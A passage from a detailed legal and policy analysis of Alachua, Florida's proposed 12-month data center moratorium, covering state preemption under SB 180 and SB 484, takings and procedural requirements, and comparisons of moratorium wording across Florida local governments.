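5. Local governments therefore keep their existing rules for large load customers but cannot add stricter ones, including a moratorium.

FSU College of Law's *Local Governments Still Matter* gives this view some support. It says the law creates no statewide approval process for data center sites and local controls remain "subject to state and local law," which would include SB 180. The failure of SB 840 also supports this view, since a legislature that declined to lift the freeze in general may not have meant to lift part of it without saying so.

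The argument for the pause is somewhat stronger when the project needs 50 megawatts or more, and the bill's drafting history supports it. In February, all of Florida Senate's *CS for SB 484* (2026) was due to take effect on July 1, but the legislature later made section 163.326 effective the day the bill became law. It had little reason to hurry if local governments could not use the authority for another 17 months. The state also seems to have little interest in defending data centers against local limits. In April, Busch reports, the Secretary of Commerce wrote to the mayor of Fort Meade to criticize the planning behind a very large data center that the city had approved. But the February text already had the phrase "granted by law," and the legislature kept it, so a judge who focuses on the wording could still rule against Alachua.

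### Data centers below 50 megawatts

SB 484 gives much less support to a pause that covers smaller data centers. Section 163.326 protects authority over large load customers, and a 10-megawatt data center isn't one. A city could argue that the introductory finding treats every data center as large, because it refers to "data centers and other large load customers." That argument is weak because the same sentence relies on the 50-megawatt definition.

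If a developer proposed a data center that used only the 27 megawatts advertised as available now at the battery site, SB 484 would not protect Alachua's decision to pause it. The moratorium's legal support could therefore be weakest for pausing the project that residents feared.

The city would then have to defend the pause under SB 180 alone. It could repeat its argument that the law bars moratoriums only on storm-damaged property, or try to show that its existing rules already exclude data centers, so the pause takes nothing away from an applicant. Before the second reading, staff should therefore establish how the current land development regulations treat data centers. Even if the rules exclude them, a developer could ordinarily ask to change the rules, and a pause on zoning applications would remove that option.

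Many local governments have accepted this risk. Palm Beach County listed ten that had adopted moratoriums, and seven of those moratoriums covered projects outside SB 484's protection. Pasco County set its threshold at 2.5 megawatts and Bay County at 5, while Clay, Nassau, Jackson, Citrus and Miami-Dade counties had no threshold. Only Holmes, Leon and Walton counties used 50 megawatts. The number of counties taking the risk may be politically reassuring, but it is not evidence that a court would agree with them.

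Lakeland took the safer course by tying its pause to SB 484's definition, Tampa Bay 28 reported. A city that also wants to cover smaller centers could put them in a separate clause, so that a judge could strike down that clause and leave the rest of the pause in force.

### How long a city may pause, and for what purpose

Even without SB 180, a landowner could argue that a moratorium amounts to taking property without paying for it, which the U.S. Constitution forbids. The leading case is *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 2002. In the early 1980s, the agency imposed two moratoriums, lasting 32 months in total, that stopped nearly all building on environmentally sensitive land around Lake Tahoe while it wrote a regional plan. The landowners argued that the government automatically owed them compensation because they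 could not build during that time.

The court disagreed by 6 votes to 3. It held that a temporary moratorium is not automatically a taking, even if it stops all building while it lasts. Judges must look at the circumstances, including how much the owner lost, what the owner could reasonably have expected and why the government acted. The majority worried that an automatic rule would push governments to rush their planning decisions. But it suggested that a moratorium lasting more than a year may deserve "special skepticism."

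Alachua's pause looks fairly safe on this test. It would last 12 months and stop only one kind of development, so the owner of the battery site could still rent out buildings or sell to a manufacturer. An extension would be harder to defend, particularly if the city had done little planning in the first year.

State law gives cities another reason to limit a moratorium to a year. The City of North Port's *Data Center Application Info* lists the Bert Harris Act among the laws relevant to the city's proposed moratorium. The act lets owners seek compensation for severe restrictions on their property, even ones that are not takings under the Constitution. It generally excludes temporary effects, but one that lasts longer than a year may qualify, depending on the circumstances. North Port's proposed 18-month moratorium would exceed a year, but Alachua's 12-month moratorium would not.

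The main Florida precedent on a moratorium's purpose is *WCI Communities v. City of Coral Springs*, from 2004. The city had temporarily paused development applications while it reconsidered its rules. A developer challenged the pause, and Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal upheld it. Alachua is in a different appellate district, but the decision binds trial judges there unless their own appeals court has ruled otherwise.

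Madison County, in north Florida, cited the case in a draft data center moratorium included in its *Regular Meeting Jul 08 2026 Agenda* (2026). According to the draft, the government must intend to preserve the status quo, and the pause must be rationally connected to the government's effort to change development rules. This test is lenient because a judge asks only whether the connection is reasonable, not whether a pause was the best choice. It also sets no fixed length for the pause.

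The city does need to show that it is really working on new rules. It was already revising its comprehensive plan. Madison's draft includes a finding that the county's existing regulations cannot properly address data centers, and Alachua could make a similar finding if its staff can support it. Commissioners should be careful not to present the pause in public as a way to keep data centers out for good, because a challenger could then argue that planning was never the purpose.

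For smaller data centers, this requirement is hard to reconcile with SB 180. The pause is easiest to justify if the city is preparing stricter rules, but SB 180 forbids the city even to propose such rules before October 1, 2027. If the commission adopted the pause on October 19, 2026, the earliest date its charter allows, and it took effect that day, the pause would end around October 19, 2027. The city could hold a first reading of stricter zoning rules on October 1 and a second on October 15, about four days before the pause ended. It could not change the comprehensive plan that quickly, because state agencies have to review a proposed amendment before the city adopts it.

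## The first reading on October 5, 2026, and the steps to adoption

The Alachua City Commission voted on the moratorium on Monday, October 5, a week after three absences forced it to cancel a meeting. Rodriguez-Escamilla described the vote as near-unanimous, which on a five-member commission means 4-1 if everyone attended or 3-1 if one member was away. Florida law doesn't let a commissioner who is present abstain without a possible conflict of interest, so the remaining vote was most likely a no.

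The ordinance went further than Vice Mayor Jennifer Ringersen's September motion because it stopped the city from accepting applications. The Independent Florida Alligator had described the motion only as a halt to new permits.

Some residents had studied the agenda before the meeting and were concerned about the ordinance's wording, according to a photo caption in Rodriguez-Escamilla's report. Commissioners can still amend the wording before the second reading.

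A resident who wants the exact text can ask the city clerk for the October 5 agenda packet. The ordinance's number probably begins with 26, since the city numbers ordinances by year. It had reached Ordinance 26-10 by April 23, according to a public notice copied by NoticeRegistry (2026). The minutes may include each member's vote, the dissenter's reason and any explanation that Bryan Thomas, the planning director, gave of what the pause covers. But they may give only the vote totals, because state law requires a record of each member's vote on final passage but not on a first reading. There may also be no video of the meeting. In August, Mainstreet Daily News reported a survey in which 81 percent of respondents said they would watch government meetings if the city livestreamed them, which suggests that it did not yet do so.

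### What the city must do before the second vote

Section 166.041 of the Florida Statutes sets the procedure for city ordinances. An ordinance must be in writing and deal with one subject, which its title must clearly state. The commission must read at least the title aloud on two separate days. At least 10 days before adoption, the city must publish a notice with the ordinance's title, the date, time and place of the meeting, and where the public can inspect the text. In the notice, the city must also tell people that they may attend and speak.

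These requirements apply to any ordinance, including a moratorium. Alachua's charter adds the two-week gap between readings. The city followed the same sequence in 2025 with Ordinance 25-05, which amended its land development regulations to encourage mixed-use projects. Alachua County Today reported that the commission approved the first reading 3-1 and scheduled the second and final reading for September 8.

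The city publishes its ordinance notices in that newspaper, a weekly whose April 23 edition came out on a Thursday. The charter allowed a second reading as early as October 19, which required the notice to appear by October 9. If the paper kept to Thursdays, the last usable edition was October 8, three days after the first reading, or October 15 for a vote on October 26. State law also allows some official notices to run on a public website instead, so a notice missing from the newspaper may be there.

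The city may also have to prepare a business impact estimate, a short document that describes the ordinance's purpose, its likely cost to businesses and roughly how many businesses it would affect. It would have to post the estimate on its website by the day it publishes the notice. Land-use ordinances were once broadly exempt, but since October 2024 the exemption for changes to land development regulations has covered only those that a private applicant requests. A moratorium that the city initiates would therefore need an estimate unless another exemption applies.

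The question of a business impact estimate has already come up in Alachua. In 2025, before the final vote on higher water and wastewater rates, Tamara Robbins, the resident who later asked for a data center moratorium, asked whether the ordinance had one. Commissioner Jacob Fletcher asked too, and Rodolfo Valladares said it wasn't necessary, according to Alachua Chronicle. The rates passed 4-0. Whether or not the rate ordinance needed an estimate, skipping one for a moratorium would be a poor risk, because it would give a developer another argument in court. With no known applicant, staff could write the estimate in a few pages.

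The second reading also needs a quorum, which the commission failed to reach on September 28. If commissioners open a properly advertised meeting and publicly announce a new date, time and place for the vote, state law lets them continue the matter without advertising it again. If the city cancels the meeting, the safe course is to publish a new notice and wait at least another 10 days. Two commissioners can adjourn a meeting, so the city could avoid that delay if at least two attend.

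### When a pause needs stricter hearings

Section 166.041 sets a stricter procedure for an ordinance that changes "the actual list of permitted, conditional, or prohibited uses" in a zoning category. The city must hold two advertised public hearings at least 10 days apart. The first advertisement must appear at least seven days before the first hearing, and the second at least five days before the second hearing. Print advertisements must also meet rules on size and placement, so a small entry among the legal notices isn't enough.

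At least one of the hearings must take place after 5 p.m. on a weekday, unless a majority of the commission plus one member (four votes in Alachua) chooses another time. The commission does not always meet in the evening. Mainstreet Daily News reported in July that the city had moved its July 27 meeting up to noon.

Whether a moratorium triggers this procedure is debatable. The city could argue that the pause only delays applications and leaves every list of uses unchanged. A challenger could reply that barring applications for a use for a year prohibits that use for the year. In 1981, in *City of Sanibel v. Buntrock*, Florida's Second District Court of Appeal held that an island city's building moratorium needed the zoning procedure because it substantially affected the use of land. The legislature has since narrowed the statute to focus on the list of uses, which helps cities. But the older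 decision is still a risk for them, because the court considered the moratorium's effect on owners and did not exempt it merely because it was temporary.

Florida courts are strict about these notices. If a city skips a required one, a judge can declare the ordinance void, even if many residents attended the hearing and every commissioner supported it. The city would then have to start again, and a developer could argue that the pause had never lawfully stopped its application. A larger advertisement and a second hearing take little money or effort by comparison.

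For October 5 to count as the first of the two hearings, the advertisement had to appear by September 28, or by September 24 in a newspaper published on Thursdays. If no such advertisement ran, officials can still fix the problem before adoption by treating October 5 as an introduction and scheduling two properly advertised hearings afterward. Lakeland had a similar extra step, with commissioners taking public comment on the draft on July 6 before a first official hearing planned for July 20 and a second hearing and vote planned for August 3, LkldNow reported.

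An emergency ordinance would have avoided the wait. A city can adopt one at a single meeting, without the usual notice, if two-thirds of the full commission agrees. In Alachua that takes four votes, which a 4-1 majority could supply. But the statute forbids using an emergency ordinance to change the list of uses, so the same dispute would have arisen with more at stake. Alachua would also have struggled to justify an emergency, because its planning department had said in September that no data center application was active.

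### Review by the planning board

Chapter 163 also requires a city to send its planning agency any proposal to adopt or amend a land development regulation. The agency advises on whether the proposal fits the comprehensive plan before the city acts on it. In Alachua, that agency would be the Planning & Zoning Board. The board has up to two months to respond, after which the commission may act without its advice.

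Other Florida counties have treated a moratorium as a matter for their planning boards. Bay County, in the Panhandle, passed a resolution in 2026 directing staff to study data centers. The resolution mentioned a possible moratorium, but enacting one would require the planning board's involvement, according to LCP News' *County Commission Takes Vote on Resolution Concerning Data Centers*. Palm Beach County handled its pause as a revision to its land development code and prepared a staff report, *Large-Scale Data Center Moratorium* (2026), for its zoning commission. Marion County's planning commission held a hearing on the county's draft moratorium, 352today reported.

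A planning board can also advise on what the pause should cover. In March, DeSoto County rezoned 34 acres at a decommissioned power plant for the company DCIP Group, which then applied to rezone more than 800 additional acres. On July 7 the planning commission recommended that a moratorium cover those applications, according to Suncoast Searchlight. Such advice does not bind the elected commission, but the law requires that the board get a chance to review the proposal. A city is therefore in a much better position if it disagrees with its board than if it skips the review.

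In August 2026, Alachua's commission debated whether extending board members' terms had violated the charter, according to Mainstreet Daily News. A challenger might cite that dispute to attack the board's recommendation. This would probably fail, because courts usually accept the acts of officials who appeared to hold office properly, but the city could avoid the argument by settling the members' terms before the board votes.

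Sending the ordinance to the planning board could weaken one of Alachua's possible defenses under SB 180, which is that a pause does not amend the land development regulations. A developer could cite the referral in court as evidence that the city thought the ordinance might be such an amendment. The city attorney can reduce this risk by adding a sentence to the ordinance saying that the city followed the longer procedure as a precaution. Skipping the board would be worse, since a judge might then strike down the ordinance on procedural grounds before considering SB 180.

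### Changing the wording between readings

Commissioners who share the residents' concerns about the wording can amend the ordinance at the second reading. They have to be careful how much they change, because the public has had notice of one proposal and the commission might end up voting on a different one.

The Florida Supreme Court considered this problem in 2007 in *Neumont v. State*. Monroe County, which includes the Florida Keys, had revised a proposed restriction on short vacation rentals during the hearings without starting the process over. The court held that a county has to restart only if a change is substantial or material, meaning it alters the ordinance's original purpose. The case concerned the statute for counties, but the statute for cities has similar hearing rules.

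By that standard, Alachua could define "data center" more precisely or state what happens to applications already on file, because the ordinance would still be a temporary pause on data centers. The city could not safely turn the pause into a permanent ban. Adding other large electricity users, such as steel mills, would also be risky if the published title referred only to data centers, since a steel company reading the notice would have had no reason to attend the hearing.

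After the second reading, even a small correction requires a new ordinance, with its own notice and another two-week wait. A resident who has found a loophole should therefore send the commission replacement wording before the final vote. Asking commissioners to reject the ordinance over a sentence that could be fixed could leave the city without a moratorium.

### Applications filed between the readings

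A first reading alone has no legal force. Flagler County's commissioners unanimously approved a moratorium on first reading in July, and staff began working on permanent regulations, but the moratorium had not yet taken effect, according to the Palm Coast Observer's *Flagler County advances 12-month data center moratorium* (2026). In Alachua, too, a developer who applied the day after the October 5 vote would have applied under the existing rules.

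The city should accept such an application, which starts the deadlines in section 166.033 of the Florida Statutes. The city has five business days to confirm receipt and 30 days to tell the applicant whether the application is complete. Once it is complete, the city has 120 days to decide, or 180 if the decision needs a public hearing. If a developer had applied on October 12 and the commission had adopted the moratorium on October 26, the city would still have had more than two weeks to check whether the application was complete. It would not have had to approve anything before the moratorium began.

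What happens next depends partly on the pending-ordinance rule, which Florida planners also call zoning in progress. Under this rule, a city may hold or refuse an application if, when the developer applied, the city was already working on a change that would forbid the project. Without the rule, developers would see a restriction on the agenda and use the two weeks between readings to apply before it passed.

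In *Smith v. City of Clearwater* (1980), the best-known Florida case, the Second District Court of Appeal held that a zoning change can be pending before it reaches the city commission. Active, documented work by the responsible staff can be enough, but it is not enough that someone in the planning department is merely considering the idea.

The October 5 vote is strong evidence that Alachua's moratorium was pending from that day. The city might try to show an earlier date, since Mainstreet Daily News reported on September 15 that the city was going to draft a moratorium. To do so, it would need dated drafts or instructions to staff, because the commission's September discussion ended in confusion.

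The rule does not fit a moratorium perfectly. Usually, the pending change is a permanent zoning rule that would forbid the project, and holding the application keeps the owner from building it before the rule takes effect. A pending moratorium would only delay the project. Alachua also could not easily rely on the permanent rules it was preparing, because its September draft of the comprehensive plan would have allowed data centers on industrial land. A developer could point out that the draft plan was more favorable to the project than a pause. The city would do better to rely on the moratorium itself and say that it had not yet decided on permanent rules.

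SB 180 creates a more serious problem because, if it voids the moratorium, the city can't use the moratorium to justify holding an application while the ordinance was pending. The pending-ordinance rule applies to the period before a valid ordinance takes effect, but it doesn't give the city any extra power to adopt one.

Some governments try to settle these questions in the ordinance. The draft for Hamilton County, on the Georgia border, puts property and business owners "on notice" of pending regulations and freezes applications filed before the moratorium takes effect, according to an agenda document posted by WWALS (2026). Under the draft, the eventual rules could be less intensive, more intensive or possibly a prohibition. Leaving the rules open helps show that the county has not prejudged the outcome, but it also makes it harder to show that a particular project would break them. The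 freeze on filed applications is therefore the more useful part of the draft. Some South Florida cities instead have a standing procedure for declaring zoning in progress, and Alachua's attorney should check whether the city's code has one.

An application filed between the readings does not normally give the developer a vested right, which is legal protection to proceed under the old rules. In Florida, an owner usually has to show that it made a substantial investment or other major commitment in good faith because of something the city did. A developer that bought land on October 6 would have trouble arguing that it did not know a pause was coming, but one that had already spent money in reliance on an earlier city approval would have a much better case.

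The safest response for a planner at the front desk is to log the application and give the applicant a letter that identifies the proposed ordinance and the date of its second reading. The letter should also say that the city has not approved the project and that the pause may apply to it. Refusing the application could lead to a lawsuit over the refusal, while accepting it without such a letter could help the developer claim later that the city had encouraged the project.

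### Whether the second reading took place

As of early December 2026, no news report showed that the commission had held a second reading. Whether Alachua's moratorium took effect is therefore unconfirmed, as are any final vote, start date and end date.

The lack of coverage is weak evidence that the vote did not happen. Mainstreet Daily News published Alachua stories on October 16 and November 19 without a headline about a second reading, but it also ran no headline about the first reading, which certainly took place. A final vote that went as expected could easily have gone unreported. The commission might equally have postponed the vote to revise the wording, or faced an objection under SB 180.

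The reliable way to find out whether the city adopted the moratorium is to ask the city clerk for a signed copy of the ordinance and the minutes of the meeting where it passed. A newspaper notice headed "notice of enactment" might show only that the city had scheduled the final vote, because state law requires a notice before that vote. The commission's approval in October is also not enough to show that the pause is in force.

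October 19 was the earliest possible date, but October 26 was more likely. The commission's meetings on July 27, September 14 and September 28 all fell on the second or fourth Monday of the month, and October 26 was the first such Monday at least two weeks after the first reading.

A Florida city ordinance takes effect 10 days after it passes unless it sets another date. Lakeland's moratorium took effect immediately after a 4-3 vote, LkldNow reported, so developers had no time to apply before it began. If Alachua's ordinance had passed on October 26 without its own effective date, the moratorium would have begun on November 5, giving developers another 10 days to apply.

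A city can create the 10-day wait by accident if it copies a county's language. Clay County's ordinance, which Putnam County (2026) reproduces, takes effect "as prescribed by Florida general law." For a county, that means when the state receives the filed ordinance, which can be very soon after the vote. In a city ordinance, the same words would mean waiting 10 days.

Clay County's 12-month moratorium runs from its effective date but ends early if the county's new rules take effect first. If Alachua counted the same way and passed its ordinance on October 26, its moratorium would end no later than October 26, 2027, if it took effect immediately, or November 5, 2027, if it took effect on the default date. A later second reading would push both end dates later. The city would be open to new applications for longer in 2026, but the commission would have more time to adopt stricter rules between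 October 1, 2027, when SB 180's restrictions expire, and the end of the moratorium.

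## Wording that decides what a pause stops

Two moratoriums that sound alike can stop different projects, so the residents who worried about the wording of Alachua's ordinance were right to read it closely. Lakeland's moratorium, printed in full in the City of Lakeland's *Proposed Ordinance No. 26-018* (2026), is a useful comparison because it is in force and deals with most of the choices a drafter faces.

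### Project Swan and the 4-3 vote

Lakeland's pause began with Project Swan, a data center that Ryan Companies proposed for a site west of downtown. Tyler Lohmiller, speaking for the developer, told commissioners on July 6 that the finished building would cover about 500,000 square feet and draw roughly 100 megawatts, according to LkldNow. When the public learned of the project, the company had asked the city to annex land for it and was in concept review, an early staff check of utilities, traffic and zoning. It had not applied for a land-use or zoning change.

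Lakeland's leaders asked in June for a pause on large data centers, Tampa Bay 28 reported, but the ordinance that passed on August 3 covers every data center, whatever its size, and any other customer that expects to reach 50 megawatts. It therefore goes beyond the projects that SB 484 clearly leaves to local governments, although it borrows that law's definitions.

That breadth nearly defeated the ordinance. Terry Coney, Guy LaLonde Jr., Chad McLeod and Mayor Sara Roberts McCarley voted yes, while Stephanie Madden, Mike Musick and Ashley Troutman voted no, LkldNow (2026) reported. All three dissenters said they supported a pause. Troutman wanted smaller proposals to continue through normal review while the city studied exceptionally large power users. Madden thought a small data center in an existing warehouse might bring fewer trucks than another distribution center would.

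### Which buildings count

Lakeland copied the state's definition of a data center, which covers both whole buildings and "a facility within a larger structure" that uses environmental controls to keep the equipment working. An air-conditioned server room in a hospital fits that definition.

Lakeland added an exemption for server rooms, network closets and similar areas so that its pause would not block hospitals. To qualify, an area must be "customarily incidental and subordinate" to the building's main use, which cannot be a data center. It must also support the occupant's own operations, not those of third parties elsewhere.

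City Attorney Palmer Davis summarized the test as whether a data center serves outside users or the business itself. The ordinance is stricter than his summary. An AI company that built a data center only to train its own models would have no outside users, but the exemption wouldn't apply because the building's main use would still be as a data center. A hospital could also lose the exemption if it began storing records for independent clinics.

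Hernando County's *Ordinance No. 2026-15* (2026) uses the same state definition without an exemption for server rooms. Read literally, it would stop a medical office from getting a permit to build one. The owner could appeal, or pay $500 to ask for a hardship exception. But the criteria for an exception concern earlier county approvals and money spent in reliance on them, and a doctor planning a first server room would have neither. County staff probably wouldn't enforce the pause this way, but a business owner shouldn't have to rely on that.

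Other governments wrote their own definitions. *Pass the moratorium* (News4JAX, 2026) reports that Nassau County's draft covers buildings used for "remote storage, processing or distribution of large amounts of data," with cryptocurrency mining, AI, cloud storage and streaming as examples. This is closer to what residents have in mind, and the word "remote" would probably exempt a server room used only by its own building. But "large amounts" has no numerical threshold, so staff and applicants could argue over it.

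Cleveland, Ohio, paused only "standalone, principal-use" data centers, according to the City of Cleveland's *Cleveland City Council Approves Temporary Pause on New Standalone Data Centers* (2026). That short phrase protects offices and hospitals, but a developer could add other uses to a project and argue that it no longer stands alone. The North Port proposal already includes about 123,200 square feet of offices, nearly 14 percent of its floor area.

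The riskiest wording for Alachua would be "AI data center" without a definition, because Project Swan's developer rejected that label. Lohmiller called the 100-megawatt project a "cloud data storage edge facility," meaning one close to its users so data reaches them faster. Lakeland's definition depends on the equipment in the building, whatever the project is called.

A developer could also describe a data center as a warehouse. A north Florida county's draft, posted by WWALS (2026), would require every applicant to disclose in writing any intention to build a data center. If an applicant conceals it, the county may deny a pending application or take enforcement action against an issued permit. The clause would add a line to every application form, including those for house extensions, but that seems a small burden.

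### A size threshold or none

The main argument for a threshold is that data centers vary widely in size. Brian Rewis, Lakeland's community and economic development director, said Cologix, an existing facility in the city, uses 0.7 percent as much electricity as the state's 50-megawatt threshold. That is 0.35 megawatts, so Project Swan would use nearly 300 times as much. A threshold also keeps small operators from opposing the pause. At a Pasco County hearing, a man who had built a smaller data center said he did not want to stop the moratorium and asked only that the county use the state's 50-megawatt line, according to Tampa Bay 28's *Pasco County commissioners vote to move forward with data center moratorium*. He called that line a state "ban," but it only defines a category in state law.

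Flagler County instead broadened its ordinance to cover every data center. Just before the final vote on August 3, Commissioner Andy Dance persuaded his colleagues to strike "large-scale" from the text. He argued that the county meant to study each type of data center and might need different rules for each, Observer Local News reported. Davis gave a more practical reason for broad wording in Lakeland, saying the existing code gave staff no clear basis for approving a small data center that serves outside customers while rejecting a larger one.

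A moratorium could also set a threshold between these positions. Savannah, Georgia, drafted a moratorium with a 10-megawatt threshold and a separate bar on converting industrial buildings of 200,000 square feet or more. The conversion clause covers projects in large buildings even when their power needs are uncertain. It would also stop some of the warehouse projects that Madden thought might be harmless.

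St. Johns County used size categories to define its pause. On November 3, its commissioners voted unanimously for a one-year pause on medium- and large-scale data centers, effective November 13, according to WOKV's *St. Johns Commissioners place moratorium on data centers* (2026). County officials said no applications were active. *St. Johns County bans data centers for at least a year* (Hertz, 2026) does not mention in its headline that smaller data centers could still go ahead. State law defines "large-scale" but not "medium." The South Florida Regional Planning Council (2026) noted that a Florida Senate staff analysis sorts data centers into micro, small, medium, large-scale and hyperscale. An ordinance that uses those categories should include the numbers that define them.

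Walton County's ordinance leaves unclear whether its large-load threshold applies to data centers. It prohibits "Large Load Customers, specifically including all Data Centers," which could mean every data center or only those that are large load customers. The word "all" supports the first reading, but "including" supports the second, because a 5-megawatt data center isn't a large load customer and can't be included among them.

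### Splitting a project

Sierra Club suggested that Alachua define large-scale data centers by electricity demand so that developers could not avoid the rule by relabeling a project or dividing it into phases. A demand threshold helps prevent relabeling, but by itself it gives developers a reason to divide a project, because each phase may fall below the threshold.

The listing for the battery site in Alachua, for example, advertises 27 megawatts now and up to 57 in total. Under a 50-megawatt threshold, a developer could apply for a 27-megawatt first phase during the pause, then apply for the other 30 megawatts after it ended. The city could object that the expected peak was 57 megawatts all along, but it would need evidence of the developer's plans.

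The state counts the tenants of a shared data center together, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by dividing the load among tenants. But the state doesn't count one customer's separate locations together, and it doesn't define "location." A developer could divide a site into two lots with separate electric meters and claim that they were separate locations. A local ordinance can prevent this by counting the full planned load of all phases, including any on adjoining land that has the same owner or uses the same substation. A pause without a threshold avoids the problem altogether, which is probably the best practical argument for Lakeland's approach.

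### Which official acts stop

Lakeland will not "accept, process, review or approve" data center applications of almost any kind, including comprehensive plan changes, rezonings, variances and building permits. The list is long enough that a developer can't get around the pause by finding a step the drafters forgot.

Palm Beach County's commissioners unanimously adopted a pause on September 24 (Dorsainvil, 2026, *Palm Beach County commissioners unanimously approve moratorium*) with a shorter list of what it stops. The text in the county's staff report covers plan amendments and zoning applications but does not mention building permits. That is enough if every large data center needs zoning approval first, and it does not involve the building department. But it could fail to stop an owner who needs only a building permit to put servers in an existing industrial building. Alachua should use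 the longer list because the battery site already has 12 buildings.

Drafters should check long lists for conflicts. One part of Hernando's ordinance bars building permits for data centers, while another lets the county issue them to any project that received final development plan approval before or during the pause. A planner can read the second part as an exception to the first, but the drafters should have written it as one.

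### Applications filed before the pause

Lakeland's pause covers any pending application for which the city has not issued a final order or permit. Under the ordinance, a concept review, a meeting with staff or even a finding that an application is complete does not create a vested right. Project Swan had reached only concept review, so the pause stopped it. Valid vested rights survive, but a developer who claims them has to go to court because the ordinance creates no appeal within the city.

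DeSoto County, by contrast, approved a one-year pause on July 28 that exempts the rezoning applications DCIP Group had already filed for more than 800 acres. Commissioners made the exemption on their attorney's advice, according to Suncoast Searchlight's *DeSoto approves data center moratorium, but controversial project can advance* (2026). DCIP hopes to build more than a dozen data centers. Four commissioners voted for the pause, and a fifth recused himself.

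The county had reason to be careful, because it had supported the project, tried to speed it up through a special economic program and rezoned the first 34 acres in March. A company could cite all of that in court as encouragement. But the county's caution meant that the pause exempted the project that had drawn crowds to the meetings.

On August 31, North Port's commission advanced a compromise, an 18-month pause that lets staff keep reviewing the pending 896,000-square-foot project but bars final approval. City Attorney Michael Fuino had warned that stopping the review could lead to a legal challenge, because applicants ordinarily get a chance to fix the problems that staff find, Doleatto reported. Commissioner Demetrius Petrow cast the only vote against the pause because he wanted the application stopped entirely. The final vote was due on September 22. The City of North Port lists a data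 center discussion at that meeting but not its outcome.

Letting review continue gives the city information about a real project and lets the applicant keep its place. But the applicant may spend 18 months paying engineers for a project that the new rules could forbid. The wait can also exceed the state deadline for deciding a complete application, which is 180 days at most. A city that copies North Port should ask the applicant to agree in writing to an extension, since a local ordinance may not be able to suspend a deadline in state law.

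The cutoff date also affects which projects a pause stops. North Port's developer resubmitted its application online minutes after the August 31 meeting began, according to Suncoast Searchlight's *Seven hours, 400 comments, packed City Hall*. A pause that exempts everything filed before it takes effect, as Hernando's does, gives developers a strong reason to file quickly. *Data center still under consideration as Martin County moratorium takes effect* (Breckenridge, 2026) reports that a project that met the requirements and was submitted before the second reading on October 27 stayed under consideration.

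Palm Beach County's staff report describes a stricter cutoff, under which an application continues only if the county has found it complete before the effective date. A hastily assembled application would probably miss that cutoff. Citrus County's attorneys used an earlier date, saying the pause would not apply to a pending industrial park rezoning because the applicant had filed it before commissioners began discussing a moratorium (Mills, *Citrus County moves toward data center pause as concerns grow*). For Alachua, a cutoff of October 5 would be easy to prove and would prevent applicants from avoiding the pause by rushing to file after the first reading.

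### Existing data centers

Lakeland lets existing data centers operate, maintain their buildings and make repairs during the pause, but they may not expand or "intensify." Without that ban, a developer could buy a small data center and enlarge it. However, the ordinance does not define intensification. A company that replaces old servers in the same room may use more electricity without adding floor space, and it would not know whether it had broken the rule.

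This is a real burden for a company the size of Cologix and has little public benefit. A city could instead allow growth up to a fixed limit, such as half a megawatt. An inspector could check compliance using the electric bill.

### Utility service outside the city

A city can't control land use beyond its boundary, but it may sell electricity and water there. A speaker at Lakeland's August hearing said nearly 70 percent of Lakeland Electric's service area was outside the city. The ordinance therefore also applies to data centers and large load customers outside the city that would use its electric, water, wastewater or other utilities, and it bars staff from processing their service requests.

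This prevents a developer from moving a project across the boundary and still relying on the city's power plant. It also gives the utility time to decide who pays for a new substation if a customer cancels. Scott Bishop, the utility's acting general manager, said the largest customer on a single meter used about 18 megawatts and had grown gradually. No new customer had ever asked for 50 or 100 megawatts at once.

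The utility service clause carries more legal risk than the rest of the ordinance. A landowner outside the city could argue that a public utility has to serve everyone in its territory, and that the city's land planning powers do not justify refusing service there. A city should therefore put utility service in its own section, with separate findings about capacity and cost, so that a court could strike down that section and leave the pause inside the city in force. Alachua runs its own utilities, and this clause might be its only way to affect a project on any part of the battery site that turns out to be county land.

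### How long, and how it ends

Lakeland's 12-month pause can end early only if the commission passes another ordinance. Many governments chose pauses that end automatically. The Clay County ordinance that Putnam County reproduced expires when an amendment to the plan, the development regulations or the county code "relating to Data Center Facilities" takes effect. The owner then waits no longer than necessary, but if the county first adopted a short amendment that only defined data centers, a developer could argue that the pause had ended before the main rules were ready. Hernando's pause ends when the board adopts its new rules, which could leave a period with neither the pause nor the new rules in force if the rules take effect later. The safest wording ends the pause when the last of the planned amendments takes effect.

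The case for an 18-month moratorium is that rules take time to write. Petrow favored that length in July because North Port's code did not define a large-scale data center (WGCU, *North Port City Commissioners to continue talks regarding data center moratorium*, 2026). Leon County also chose 18 months, for large-scale applications only (Harter, *Leon County commissioners approve data center moratorium*, 2026). But the work can go faster. Ormond Beach adopted an 18-month pause, yet its schedule has a permanent ban taking effect on February 13, 2027, less than six months after the commission was to discuss it (Observer Local News, *Ormond Beach to proceed with data center ban during 18-month moratorium*, 2026).

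An extension clause lets a city start with a one-year pause and add time only if it needs to. DeSoto's planning commission had recommended a second year, but Commissioner Elton Langford said the county could extend the pause later if it didn't have its "ducks in a row." Lake County has already extended its pause through June 2027 to allow more time for rulemaking, according to WFTV's *Lake County extends data center moratorium through June 2027* (2026).

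Hernando County allows one extension of up to 120 days, after public hearings and a finding of reasonable progress. The draft that WWALS posted requires similar findings but allows repeated 90-day extensions, so an applicant could never be sure when the pause would end. Hernando's version is fairer and would suit Alachua. If a 12-month pause ended on October 26, 2027, a 120-day extension would carry it to February 23, 2028, well past the end of SB 180's restrictions. The city would then have to defend a pause longer than a year.

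### Three applications under each wording

Suppose three applicants come forward just after a pause takes effect. The first wants to build a 40-megawatt data center. The second is a landlord whose two tenants each expect to use 30 megawatts in one building. The third is a hospital that needs a building permit for a server room to store its own patient records.

| Wording | 40-megawatt data center | Two 30-megawatt tenants | Hospital server room | The 40-megawatt project, if filed a month earlier |
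|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakeland | Stopped | Stopped | Allowed | Stopped |
| Palm Beach County | Allowed | Stopped | Allowed | Allowed |
| Hernando County | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped, if read literally | Continues |
| DeSoto County | Stopped | Stopped | Unclear | Continues, if it is a rezoning |
| North Port (first-reading version) | Stopped | Stopped | Unclear | Reviewed, but no final approval |
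| St. Johns County | Very likely stopped | Very likely stopped | Very likely allowed | Unclear |

The 40-megawatt project shows the effect of a threshold most clearly. It would use as much electricity as about 27,000 average homes, yet Palm Beach County would have to accept the application. The draft that WWALS (2026) posted would also allow the project, because the draft covers only data centers that are also large load customers. In St. Johns County, the project could avoid the pause only if 40 megawatts counted as small, which is hard to imagine.

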